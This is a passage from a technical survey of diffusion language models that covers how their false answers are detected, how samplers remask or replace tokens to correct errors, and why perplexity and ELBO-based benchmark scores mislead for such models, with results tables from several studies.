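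The joint entropy of the remaining blanks can't exceed the state entropy h times the number of blanks. The gap between the two is the total correlation, so state entropy overstates the model's uncertainty when the blanks depend strongly on one another.

Chen and colleagues also prove that if the average path entropy of the model's runs differs from that of reference runs, the two sets of runs must differ by at least a certain amount. This is a reason to match the reference's path entropy, though they take it as a reason to prefer low path entropy. An overconfident model's path entropy may already be too low. Matching the averages also doesn't guarantee that the runs become alike. Low path entropy is evidence that one attempt is better than another, but the better attempt may still be false.

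### What hidden states add as the answer forms

Entropy summarises only the model's predictions, and the hidden states behind them may contain more information. Miglani and colleagues had found that activations at the last step could help tell working programs from failing ones, but left open when that information appears. In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) looked for it at seven points in 128-step runs of LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, training a simple linear classifier at each point to predict whether the finished answer would be right.

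The tasks were producing structured data in JSON, doing arithmetic (GSM8K), writing short programs (MBPP) and answering multiple-choice science questions (ARC). The ranges cover both models.

| Task | AUROC at the first step | Best AUROC later |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0.78 to 0.80 | about 0.04 higher |
| GSM8K | 0.67 to 0.71 | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| MBPP | 0.75 to 0.76 | 0.84 to 0.87 |
| ARC | 0.61 to 0.67 | 0.71 to 0.75 |

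A classifier can predict success before the sampler has filled in anything, but Chiu and Liu show that this mostly reflects how hard the prompt is. A classifier applied to the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B at the end of the same prompt did about as well on most tasks. In a more direct test on the JSON task, they began five runs per prompt from different random starting points, and after one step they continued only the run that the classifier rated most likely to succeed. This didn't improve accuracy, so the early signal can identify hard prompts but can't pick out the better attempts at a given prompt.

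The later gain must come from something that happens during the run. Chiu and Liu describe it as unique to diffusion, but their experiment can't establish this because they read the autoregressive model only at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The natural comparison would be to read it again after it had written its answer, as SAPLMA does. On ARC with Dream, the signal stayed at about 0.61 until the last step and then jumped to 0.71, which suggests that the classifier was partly reading the answer itself.

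The hidden states seem to contain more information about whether an answer is false than the entropy does. Classifiers trained on them had AUROCs 0.05 to 0.18 higher on average than one trained on entropy and top probability. This is stronger evidence than the near-tie that Miglani and colleagues found on 19 problems. Answer length explains part of the signal, but comparing only answers of similar length lowered AUROC by at most 0.09.

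Chiu and Liu suggest using these classifiers to stop failing runs early. In a simulation on GSM8K with LLaDA, this avoided 61% of the denoising steps. But the classifier was correct in only 73.5% of cases, compared with 66.3% for always predicting success. A system that relied on the classifier would therefore often abandon answers that were going to be right.

### How a stable run can end in a falsehood

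Chang and colleagues describe three patterns in the records of false answers. In the first, right and wrong answers appear together. When the model was asked for the most common human blood type, its draft contained both "O", the right answer, and "A" before it settled on "A". In the second, the model produces one wrong answer after another. When it was asked who starred in a television comedy, the right answer was Warwick Davis, but it produced "Hugh Mack", then "Tom F.", then "Tom Hardy". In both cases the record is unstable, and a detector can look for that instability.

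Chang and colleagues call the third pattern a persistent error. When asked for the capital of the United States between 1785 and 1790, the model had "Philadelphia" by step 8, still had it at steps 31 and 59, and gave it as the final answer. The right answer is New York. Philadelphia became the capital in 1790, so the model had probably learned a strong association that is true of slightly different years.

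Entropy, changes of guess and differences between drafts describe how the model's predictions relate to one another, but don't check them against facts about the world. If the model has learned a falsehood as firmly as it has learned most facts, the run that produces the falsehood looks like one that produces a fact. In Li, Liu and Zhang's test with substituted answers, LLaDA gave wrong trivia answers nearly the same probability as right ones, which suggests that this is common.

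The sampler can also make a run look more stable than the model's knowledge justifies. Once a basic masked model fills in "Philadelphia", the remaining blanks are easier to predict because they only have to fit a sentence about Philadelphia. An early error can therefore lead to low entropy for the rest of the run, even if the model would have been uncertain about that word a few passes later.

Asking a model the same question again doesn't necessarily reveal a false answer, because the model will repeat a falsehood it has learned firmly. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.441 for LLaDA on CommonsenseQA in Chang and colleagues' test, slightly worse than chance. Qian and colleagues attribute such results to multiple-choice answers that are confident but wrong. The denoising record was still useful on these questions, where TraceDet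 reached 0.772 after training.

The detectors' scores give a rough idea of how many false answers could have records that look just like those of right answers. Suppose a detector ranks this share s of false answers at random and ranks all other false answers perfectly. Its AUROC is then 1 − s/2, so TRE's 0.822 on TriviaQA would correspond to s = 36%. The true share is probably lower, because a real detector also misranks answers whose records do differ. But if it is close to 36%, a large part of LLaDA's false answers would pass any check based only on the model's uncertainty.

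## Can a diffusion model correct its own mistakes?

Basic masked diffusion models such as LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B don't change a token once the sampler has filled its position. Diffusion language models are often said to "refine" a text, but these basic models refine only their guesses for the positions that are still blank.

Researchers have found several ways around this, which mostly repair words that clash with the surrounding text. They typically raise scores by a point or two on mathematics and code and by almost nothing on trivia. The one method with a large gain on trivia compares eight parallel runs and can also look up evidence.

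### Why a filled position stays filled

Masked diffusion corrupts training texts only by hiding tokens, so every visible token is correct, and reversing the corruption should leave it unchanged. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an influential early masked model enforced this with a constraint called "carry-over unmasking". The sampler copies each visible token to the next step, whatever the network predicts for that position.

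During generation, however, the visible tokens are the model's own predictions, and some are wrong. Correcting them requires finding the errors and replacing tokens already in place. Replacement is easy to add to a sampler, but finding the errors is harder because the model was never trained on wrong visible tokens. That probably helps explain why LLaDA kept most of its own wrong tokens when Yu and colleagues fed them back to it.

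### Remasking at random or by a learned score

ReMDM, an early remedy, remasks tokens at random without checking them for errors. As Yao describes it, each filled position has a small probability σ of turning back into a mask at every step, and later passes fill it again. In a filled block of 32 tokens with two errors, σ = 0.1 remasks an average of three correct tokens and only 0.2 wrong ones per step. The benefit comes from predicting the remasked tokens again when more of the text is in place.

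Correcting mistakes by remasking takes many passes. Wang and colleagues tested ReMDM on models about the size of GPT-2, using a larger GPT-2 model to measure the perplexity of the generated text. With 1,024 passes, random remasking lowered perplexity from 88.5 to 68.3. With 32 passes, perplexity fell only from 169.9 to 166.3.

PRISM instead learns which tokens to reopen. Fomenko, Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *NAVIRA*, explain that it adds a second output to a trained model, which gives every filled token a quality score. The score estimates

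P(the original token at position i is yᵢ | the rest of the text, with position i hidden)

where yᵢ is the token now in that position. Training uses partly filled texts and labels each token by whether it matches the original. Each step of generation then works as follows:

1. Run the model once to get quality scores for the filled positions and predictions for the blanks.
2. Turn the filled positions with the lowest scores back into masks.
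3. Fill some of the blanks using the predictions from step 1.

The model made the predictions in step 3 while the suspect tokens were still visible, so those tokens can distort the predictions even though the sampler removes them. Fomenko and colleagues fix this by running the model a second time after step 2. They also found that PRISM kept reopening the same positions and that its text became less varied with more passes. Their method therefore chooses which positions to reopen at random, favoring those with lower scores.

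In tests on a 170-million-parameter model, the second run made the text more fluent. Random selection at a fixed temperature left the text more varied but less fluent. These tests measured text quality, so they don't show whether the method makes statements more accurate.

A learned score of this kind could make some statements less accurate. Rare tokens, such as those in an obscure place name, are hard to predict, so they can get low scores even when they are correct. Fomenko and colleagues warn that the sampler may repeatedly remove valid rare tokens.

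### Replacing a token or reopening it

LLaDA2.1 corrects tokens by replacing them directly. After each pass that fills blanks, it checks the tokens already in the block. If the model's top prediction for a position differs from the current token and has a probability above a threshold (0.5 in Yao's tests), the sampler replaces the token with that prediction.

Yao argues that this combines two separate decisions, whether the current token is wrong and what should replace it. The alternative, Token-to-Mask, makes only the first decision:

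1. Check every token in the block that an earlier pass filled.
2. If the model now gives that token a probability below 0.7, turn it back into a mask.
3. Let the ordinary filling procedure predict it again on a later pass.

Suppose a sampler must complete "Marie Curie was born in □, □" and fills both blanks in one pass with "Ulm" and "Germany". The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

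| | City | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Current token and its probability | Ulm, 0.05 | Germany, 0.65 |
| Most likely token | Berlin, 0.55 | Germany, 0.65 |
| Text after replacement | Berlin | Germany |
| Text after remasking | □ | □ |
| Next pass after remasking | Warsaw, 0.85 | Poland, 0.90 |

Replacement changes the city because "Berlin" exceeds the threshold. But "Berlin" is likely only because "Germany" is next to it, and the new pair is still false. Remasking removes both tokens, so the model has to predict them from "Marie Curie". This works only because "Germany" fell below 0.7. Had "Germany" scored 0.75, it would have stayed, and the model would have predicted the city again with the wrong country still in the text.

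Yao gives several real cases from the smaller LLaDA2.1 model. In "He felt very purple", the model gave "purple" a probability of 0.00002, but its best alternative, "sad", had only 0.12, so the replacement rule left "purple" in place.

The rule can also replace a correct token with a wrong one. On a question whose answer was 857, it changed the correct "8" to "6", which had a probability of 0.64 while the surrounding text was incomplete. When the token was remasked instead, the model later predicted "8" again with a probability of 0.94. On another question, whose answer was the name Jon Kitna, the rule replaced "Jon" with "Kit".

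To separate the choice of token from the choice of action, Yao ran several combinations on the 1,319 GSM8K arithmetic problems.

| Method | Accuracy | Passes per token |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.58% | 0.28 |
| LLaDA2.1's test, then replace | 89.54% | 0.26 |
| LLaDA2.1's test, then remask | 89.76% | 0.27 |
| Low probability, then replace | 89.39% | 0.26 |
| Low probability, then remask | 91.13% | 0.58 |
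| Random remasking, σ = 0.02 | 87.11% | 0.43 |
| Random remasking, σ = 0.10, up to 8 times per position | 91.28% | 2.88 |

When LLaDA2.1's own test picks the tokens, remasking solves only three more problems than replacement. The clear gain comes from combining remasking with the low-probability test, which also doubles the number of passes. The extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain, because replacement didn't catch up when Yao gave it more passes. Random remasking reaches the same accuracy, but with about five times as many passes.

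### Gains, costs and damage

Yao then used the same settings on 16 more benchmarks. The table shows some of the results for the smaller LLaDA2.1 model.

| Test | Questions | Replace | Remask | Passes per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (code) | 164 | 76.83% | 80.49% | 0.14 → 0.29 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 198 | 43.94% | 45.96% | 0.41 → 1.12 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 1,319 | 89.61% | 91.21% | 0.26 → 0.58 |
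| C-EVAL (exams in Chinese) | 1,346 | 75.63% | 76.97% | 0.51 → 1.48 |
| MMLU-Pro (exams) | 12,032 | 63.41% | 63.56% | 0.37 → 0.97 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 17,944 | 53.18% | 53.24% | 0.83 → 2.16 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 10,042 | 79.50% | 79.38% | 0.55 → 1.50 |

Remasking did better on 15 of the 17 tests, but the biggest gains were on the smallest tests. It gained six problems on HumanEval+ and four on GPQA. Across all the tests, remasking took two to three times as many passes as replacement. On seven of them, it took more than one pass per token, which is more than an autoregressive model needs.

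The gain from remasking on the mathematics test CMATH is uncertain. *Targeted Remasking* reports 5.92 points, while *Remask, Don't Replace*, also by Yao, reports 0.09. According to *Targeted Remasking*, most errors were corrupted final answers, and remasking repaired 59.4% of these, or about 47% of all errors. For that to add 5.92 points, at least 12% of the original answers must have been wrong. In *Remask, Don't Replace*, fewer than 8% were wrong before remasking, so the baselines evidently differed.

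Remasking doesn't help every model. On GSM8K, it lowered Dream-7B's accuracy by 0.30 points and raised the LLaDA-8B base model's by 0.08. Neither model was trained to correct errors, so a low probability for a visible token may not mean the token is wrong. Yao concludes that remasking depends on such training.

Replacing suspect tokens instead of remasking them can greatly reduce accuracy. RemeDi, a diffusion model with 9 billion parameters designed to remask its least confident tokens, scored 86.28% on GSM8K. When Yao used the same confidence scores to replace tokens instead, accuracy fell to 67.02%. With the low-probability test, accuracy was 87.04% for remasking and 39.73% for replacement.

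Remasking can also oscillate, with the model filling in the same doubtful token each time the sampler reopens it. Yao therefore limits each position to three remaskings and each pass to reopening half of the eligible positions. Tighter limits may work just as well. On C-EVAL, allowing one remasking per position and reopening at most a quarter of the eligible positions gave 77.04% accuracy with 0.86 passes per token. The usual settings gave 76.97% with 1.48 passes per token.

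### Training on wrong tokens

Another approach is to show the model wrong tokens from the start. Wang and colleagues do this with Self-Correcting Discrete Diffusion (SCDD), which corrupts each training token as follows:

- With probability 1 − γ, it becomes a mask.
- With probability γρ, it stays the same.
- With probability γ(1 − ρ), it becomes a random token.

If ρ = 1, this is ordinary masked diffusion, and every visible token is correct. If ρ is lower, the model also has to predict whether visible tokens are correct, so the loss covers them too. During generation, SCDD starts from masks and can then change a wrong token without remasking it first.

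With 32 passes, SCDD's text had a perplexity of 74.5, compared with 166.3 for ReMDM's. With 1,024 passes, SCDD's was 55.7 and ReMDM's was 68.3. SCDD therefore helps most when there are few passes, which is when random remasking helps least.

The training made the same version of SCDD worse at predicting held-out web text, with a perplexity of 32.5 compared with 24.7 for a masked model. Models trained with random tokens also did worse on five of seven common-sense tests, although they couldn't revise anything in those tests.

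To check whether the corrections were right, Wang and colleagues replaced some tokens in real web texts with random ones and ran SCDD for a single pass.

| Tokens replaced | Restored exactly | Perplexity before the pass | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69.4% | 22.0 | 23.8 |
| 10 | 65.2% | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| 20 | 64.7% | 44.7 | 24.3 |
| 50 | 64.4% | 154.8 | 25.5 |

The pass greatly improved badly damaged text but made lightly damaged text slightly worse. Perplexity ended up near 24 whether the text started with 5 errors or 20, so the pass seems to introduce some errors of its own, perhaps by changing tokens that were already correct.

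Random tokens are also much easier to spot than a model's real mistakes. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, SCDD changes "The Lions haveulhu a report" to "The Lions have received a report". A false birthplace would not stand out in this way. Yao criticizes LLaDA2.1 for the same reason. Its correction training also uses random tokens, but the errors it makes while writing are plausible and fit their surroundings.

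### How DiffusionGemma revises a block

DiffusionGemma has no mask symbol, but on every pass its sampler does something similar to remasking by putting new random tokens in the positions it hasn't accepted. According to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the sampler sorts positions from lowest entropy to highest and accepts the first k, where k is the largest number for which the entropies of the first k − 1 add up to no more than 0.1.

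Suppose the five lowest entropies are 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.5. The sampler accepts the first four positions, because the first three entropies add up to only 0.051. It rejects the fifth because the first four add up to 0.111. Each position has to qualify again on every pass, so if later text makes the model's prediction for a token too uncertain, the sampler replaces that token with noise. On each pass, the model also receives an average of the vectors for all possible tokens, weighted by the probabilities it previously predicted. This keeps some information about earlier predictions even after the sampler has erased the tokens.

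The evidence that this corrects mistakes consists of a few examples. In one, the model had to say whether a frog could cross a pond when landing on a particular lily pad would always send it back. The model's top guess for the first word changed from "Yes" to "No" as it generated the explanation. Gemma 4 began with "Yes" and then explained why crossing was impossible.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked the model how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning. Its leading answer was 9 at step 4 and 8 at step 7, after it had worked out the square roots. They count this as a correction, although 9 is also right if the range includes 400, which is itself a square. The example still shows that reasoning can change an answer that comes before it in the text.

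Engels and colleagues also saw the model settle on an answer before the reasoning was finished and then fail to change it. This was common when changing the answer would have changed its length, because every later token would have had to move. They suggest that the model can correct an answer only while it is still unsure. Neither they nor Google's team reports how often corrections succeed.

The average score on GPQA Diamond and a coding test rose steadily up to 48 passes per block and then levelled off. The sampler never revises a finished block, and answers average about 16 blocks when written reasoning is on. If the model detects an error in the first block while generating the tenth, it can only point out the error in the new text.

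### Inconsistency and ignorance

These methods look for tokens that don't fit the model's other predictions, so they can catch a mismatched name or a final answer that contradicts the working. Like the detectors based on uncertainty, they miss falsehoods that the model has learned firmly.

The trivia results fit this limit. On TriviaQA, Yao's method got about 11 more questions right out of nearly 18,000, while using 2.6 times as many passes. But the answers averaged only nine tokens, which leaves little room for one part to contradict another. The gain was larger on C-EVAL, which also tests knowledge, perhaps because its answers averaged more than 800 tokens. It is therefore unclear how much of the small gain on TriviaQA is due to the model lacking knowledge and how much to it having little text to check against.

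Missing skills limit revision in the same way. DiffusionGemma could revise every cell of a sudoku and used about 41 passes per puzzle, but it solved none. After fine-tuning on sudokus, it solved 84.4% with only about 11 passes. Some of the original failures were due to format, since the model never produced a final grid in the example given.

### A test on factual questions

Shah, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, tested correction directly on factual questions. Their method assumes that a fact is doubtful if it changes when the sampler fills the blanks in a different order. It needs no training:

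1. Generate eight answers in parallel, each with its own random filling order.
2. At each position, compute the entropy of the eight final tokens, using the share of answers that have each token as its probability.
3. Flag the 20% of positions with the highest entropy, join neighbouring ones into spans, and extend each span by two tokens on either side.
4. Take the answer that agrees best with the others and remask its flagged spans.
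5. Fill the spans again in eight steps, optionally with a passage retrieved from Wikipedia.

If five answers have "Warsaw" in a position and three have "Paris", the entropy is 0.66. If all eight have "Paris", it is zero.

The tests used 500 questions from each dataset and scored answers by F1, which here measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. On LLaDA-8B, average F1 across TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CommonsenseQA rose from 62.9 to 69.0. CommonsenseQA didn't change, because all eight runs gave the same one-token answers. The largest gain was 10.7 points on TriviaQA. If that figure is for LLaDA, the averages imply a gain of about 7.6 points on HotpotQA.

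Shah and colleagues also report a headline gain of 8.3 points for LLaDA and Dream together. That must be a different kind of average, because the average over the three datasets couldn't exceed 7.1 points with no change on CommonsenseQA and no gain above 10.7.

The corrections rarely made an answer worse. On TriviaQA they improved 57 answers and worsened 5, and on HotpotQA they improved 34 and worsened 1. On RAGTruth, which checks answers against a supplied source, the method reduced the number of hallucinated spans by 38% to 44%.

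It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the retrieved evidence. Shah and colleagues say that retrieval aimed at the uncertain spans adds 3.4 points of F1 "over OSCAR", which suggests a gain on top of the 6.1 points. But they also describe retrieved evidence as part of the method. If the 6.1 points already include it, retrieval accounts for more than half of the gain and remasking for only 2.7 points. Their main breakdown of the gain doesn't include retrieval without remasking, which would help separate the two effects.

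That breakdown does show what the other parts contribute on LLaDA.

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 62.9 |
| Remask random spans | 62.8 |
| Majority vote at each position | 65.1 |
| Find uncertain spans, untargeted correction | 65.4 |
| Full method | 69.0 |

A simple vote among the eight runs gave about a third of the full gain. The order of refilling also matters. The full method fills the most confident token first and the rest in random order. Filling the spans entirely in order of confidence, as LLaDA normally does, scored 61.8, worse than making no corrections.

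The runs can also agree on a falsehood, as they did at 9% to 20% of the hallucinated positions. Shah and colleagues say that these positions need retrieved evidence, because remasking can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. But a method that looks for disagreement won't flag them for retrieval. Overall, the method flagged 67.3% of the hallucinated positions.

The method takes only 1.3 times as long as ordinary decoding because the GPUs process all eight runs together. Computation rises much more, since the model still processes eight answers.

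### Comparison with an autoregressive model that checks its work

An autoregressive model can't erase a token, but it can reread its answer and write a better one. In Zhang, Press and colleagues' snowballing test, GPT-4 identified most of its own false claims. The natural comparison would give an autoregressive model as much computation for rewriting its answer as a diffusion model gets for remasking, but the experiments above mostly compare diffusion methods with one another.

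DiffusionGemma's results give partial evidence on whether revision helps, because the same weights can write left to right or by diffusion. With written reasoning off, a left-to-right model has little chance to rework its answer, while the diffusion sampler can still revise each block. Even so, diffusion scored lower on 18 of the 20 benchmarks in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, tied on one, and scored higher only on a coding test. The ability to revise therefore didn't make up for the disadvantages of writing by diffusion.

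With reasoning on, a left-to-right model can draft, check and correct an answer before presenting it. It also does new work while reasoning, so the gain isn't all due to correction. The table below averages results from seven mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. The times are estimates for a single user, based on average answer length and speed. "Positions processed" is a rough measure of computation that counts a token each time the model runs on it.

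| Model and mode | Average score | Tokens written | Seconds | Positions processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma, no reasoning | 72.6 | 829 | 0.5 | 11,000 |
| DiffusionGemma, with reasoning | 80.8 | 4,001 | 2.7 | 52,000 |
| Same weights left to right, no reasoning | 75.9 | 1,025 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Same weights left to right, with reasoning | 86.3 | 5,184 | 25 | 5,200 |
| Gemma 4, no reasoning | 83.9 | 1,816 | 6 | 1,800 |
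| Gemma 4, with reasoning | 89.3 | 7,207 | 24 | 7,200 |

Which method looks better depends on whether they are compared by time or by positions processed. DiffusionGemma scores 80.8 with reasoning in under three seconds, while the same weights take about five seconds to score 75.9 when run left to right without reasoning. With reasoning, the left-to-right mode scores 86.3 and processes less than half as many positions as diffusion does without reasoning. The original Gemma 4 without reasoning scores higher than DiffusionGemma with reasoning, but takes about twice as long.

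## Which evaluation methods still work for diffusion models?

Tests that only need the finished text, such as comparing an answer with known facts or running a program, still work for diffusion models. But the scores depend on settings that autoregressive models don't have, and changing these settings sometimes shifts a score by more than the usual difference between two models. Tests that use the probability of a text need more care, because a diffusion model doesn't normally provide that probability exactly.

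### What the usual tests assume

Standard evaluation assumes that a model can give the exact probability of any text. Perplexity is calculated directly from it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/L) · log p(x) )

A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Many multiple-choice tests also use the probability the model assigns to text. The evaluator feeds in the question with each possible answer and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice, so the model doesn't generate any text.

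Evaluators also assume that the decoder matters little. With an autoregressive model they set a temperature and perhaps exclude unlikely tokens, but with a diffusion model they must also choose the output length, the number of passes, the block size and the rule for filling positions.

### From an exact probability to a bound

A masked diffusion model can fill ten blanks one at a time in about 3.6 million orders, and it may give the same text a different probability in each. If the sampler picks an order σ at random, the probability of the text is the average over all orders:

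p(x) = average of p(x | σ)

Nobody can compute this for a long text. But the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

log p(x) ≥ average of log p(x | σ)

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). It equals the true value only if every order gives the text the same probability.

Evaluators estimate the ELBO from K random samples. For each one, they draw a number l between 1 and L, mask l random tokens and run the model once:

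ELBO ≈ (1/K) · Σ (L/l) · Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens)

The outer sum runs over the samples and the inner one over the masked positions.

Suppose a test asks where the Danube ends and offers two answers of two tokens each. The probabilities are invented.

| | "Black Sea" | "Lake Constance" |
|---|---|---|
| First word, with both hidden | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Second word, given the first | 0.80 | 0.80 |
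| Second word, with both hidden | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| First word, given the second | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Exact probability, random order | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| ELBO, converted to a probability | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The correct answer, "Black Sea", has a probability of 0.48 from left to right and 0.10 from right to left. The average is 0.29, but the ELBO uses the geometric mean, which is 0.22. "Lake Constance" has a probability of 0.24 in both directions, so both of its means are 0.24. The model therefore assigns a higher average probability to the correct answer, but the test counts the model as wrong because it compares ELBOs.

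Sampling adds noise, so a single sample for "Lake Constance" gives 0.075, 0.64 or 0.92, depending on which words it masks. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, K. Even with 128 independent samples per answer, the standard error of the difference between the two log-scores is about 0.12, larger than the difference itself, 0.09.

The noise can change benchmark scores substantially. In *DUEL*, Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) tested LLaDA-8B on reading questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, where guessing would get 20%. The model's accuracy was 19.0% with one sample per answer, 43.9% with 32 and 55.4% with 128.

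Bounds are even harder to compare between different kinds of diffusion model. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, point out that the gap between the bound and the true value depends on the model's structure, and that evaluators usually can't compute this gap. One model can therefore look better only because its bound is tighter. Perplexity can also be a poor guide to usefulness. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and finds that a uniform-state model did best on mathematics after fine-tuning, despite its worse perplexity.

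### An exact score for a fixed filling rule

The ELBO describes a sampler that fills positions in random order, but LLaDA, Dream and LLaDA2.0 normally follow a fixed rule, such as taking the most confident prediction first. Turok and colleagues noticed that a fixed rule makes the exact probability easy to compute, because only one order can produce any given text. Their method, DUEL, finds that order by replaying generation:

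1. Mask every position and run the model.
2. Use the rule to find which positions the sampler would fill next.
3. Record the probability of the text's actual tokens at those positions, then insert those tokens.
4. Repeat until the text is complete, and add up the log-probabilities.

In the Danube example, the most confident prediction is "Black" at 0.60, so the sampler fills in the first word first. The scores are then 0.48 for "Black Sea" and 0.24 for "Lake Constance", so the test marks the model correct.

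DUEL covers rules that choose positions by confidence, entropy or a threshold, as well as left-to-right order and block decoding. It doesn't cover rules that choose positions at random, or samplers that remask or revise tokens, such as those of DiffusionGemma and LLaDA2.1. It also doesn't cover samplers that draw a word for every blank and keep the most probable draws, such as one in Fang and colleagues' comparison, because the random draws affect the order in which the blanks are filled.

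On six multiple-choice tests, LLaDA-8B averaged 54.3% accuracy with the ELBO, 56.8% with DUEL in confidence order and 58.5% with DUEL from left to right. On the LSAT reading questions, left-to-right DUEL scored 65.1%, almost ten points more than the ELBO. Confidence in the chosen answer also distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better with DUEL, with an average AUROC of 0.644 against 0.597 for the ELBO. Turok and colleagues used only tests whose answers average about 18 tokens or more, because the two methods give nearly the same results on short answers.

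Unlike the ELBO, DUEL can also compare samplers. The next table shows the perplexity of real web text under a 110-million-parameter model that generates text in blocks of 16 tokens. The ELBO gives the same upper bound of 23.5 for every cell.

| Filling rule | 1 token per pass | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 21.5 | 44.5 | 109.0 | 240.3 |
| Most confident first | 22.0 | 34.7 | 67.2 | 165.5 |
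| Largest margin between top two tokens | 22.4 | 32.3 | 57.7 | 141.3 |

Left-to-right decoding is best at one token per pass and worst at every faster setting, probably because neighbouring words depend most on each other. Reporting only the ELBO would hide both this change in ranking and the loss of quality from faster decoding.

DUEL also narrows the measured perplexity gap between diffusion and autoregressive models. For small models tested on text similar to their training data, the gap shrank by 12% to 32%. Turok and colleagues also used DUEL to rescore the trained models behind an earlier estimate that diffusion models need 16 times as much training computation as autoregressive ones, and the estimate fell to about nine times. The lower figure assumes that the diffusion model writes from left to right, one token per pass, which gives up its speed advantage. LLaDA-8B's perplexity on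 Wikipedia text fell only slightly, from 15.3 to 14.5, compared with 7.9 for Llama 3, which had far more training data.

DUEL needs one pass for each filling step, so it takes less compute than a 128-sample ELBO for a 20-token answer but far more for a long document.

### Scoring a text by whether the model would write it again

A cheaper method uses a single pass. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration*, feed the finished text back into the model with nothing masked and average the log-probabilities of its tokens:

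DiSE = (1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | the whole text), summing over the n chosen positions

This is equivalent to final-pass confidence and has the same weakness, because a model that only copied its input would give every text a perfect score. Zhong and colleagues respond that the model still uses the context. When they replaced a token with a random one, LLaDA ranked the original among its top five predictions 89% of the time, but random tokens are easier to spot than plausible mistakes.

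| Scoring method, LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Passes | ARC-Challenge | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO, 1 sample | 1 | 30.6% | 21.2% |
| ELBO, 32 samples | 32 | 47.8% | 28.6% |
| DiSE | 1 | 54.2% | 30.1% |

DiSE's lead on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, is large for a method that takes one pass. But on GPQA it beats the 32-sample ELBO by only about seven questions out of 448. The comparison also stops at 32 samples, and in Turok and colleagues' tests the ELBO kept improving up to 64 or 128.

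Zhong and colleagues also used DiSE to separate right answers from wrong ones on four mathematical tests, with five answers per question. For LLaDA-8B, the average AUROC was 0.637, compared with 0.573 for the ELBO with 32 samples. Scoring only the last ten tokens tended to work better, since these usually contain the answer. DiSE is a reasonable quick way to rank candidate answers, but it isn't the probability of a text, so a perplexity computed from it can't be compared with an autoregressive model's.

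### Perplexity judged by another model

Researchers who develop small diffusion models often avoid the problem by having another model, usually GPT-2 Large, compute the perplexity of the text their model writes. They call this generative perplexity. Its logarithm, per token, is the sum of two parts:

log(generative perplexity) = entropy of the writer's texts + KL divergence of the writer from the judge

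The KL divergence measures how far the evaluated model's distribution of texts is from the judge model's. The entropy measures how varied the evaluated model's texts are, and less variety gives a better score. A model would score best by producing the judge model's most probable text every time. If a model's entropy falls by 0.3 nats per token and the KL divergence stays the same, its perplexity falls by 26%.

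*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) presents untrained generators that exploit this. One repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency.

| Source of text | Generative perplexity (lower is better) | Entropy of words within a text | MAUVE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Plaid, a diffusion model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
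| The repeated list | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |

The list beats a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters. It also passes the usual check for repetition, the entropy of the words within each text, even though it produces the same text every time. MAUVE, which compares a set of generated texts with a set of real ones, easily detects the trick.

Trained models benefit from the same flaw. In one of Turok and colleagues' examples, a text that ended with the word "I" 264 times in a row had a generative perplexity of 4.8, while a garbled but recognisable news story had one of 336. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which a fast model's perplexity was 4.6 times lower than its rival's but an AI judge rated its text no better. The model often repeated chunks of sensible sentences, which are easy to predict but use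 many different words.

Pynadath and colleagues showed that small temperature changes could reverse the ranking of three diffusion models without making any of them obviously repetitive. They recommend running each model at many temperatures and comparing perplexities at equal word entropy. This is much better than relying on a single number, but it assumes that variety within a text reflects variety between texts, and Franca and Tong's list shows that this isn't always true.

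As a check, Turok and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 compare texts from different samplers. Its judgments gave a clear winner in 14 comparisons. DUEL's rankings matched all 14, MAUVE's matched 12 and generative perplexity's matched 8. Generative perplexity's six mismatches were all on the small model, and none were on LLaDA-8B, where the sampling settings prevented most repetition.

The judge assessed coherence and fluency but not whether the claims were true. Perplexity can't establish whether claims are true either, even when it is computed exactly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model predicts some long enough text accurately and confidently, there is another text that has very low perplexity even though the model predicts it incorrectly.

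### How settings change accuracy and truthfulness

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) report in *Test-Time Scaling in Diffusion LLMs via Hidden Semi-Autoregressive Experts* that their method, HEX, raised LLaDA-8B's accuracy on it from 28.36% to 57.46% without further training. HEX generates answers with five block sizes, from 8 to 128 tokens, and takes the most common answer, breaking ties in favor of the smallest block size. The full version runs each block size five times.

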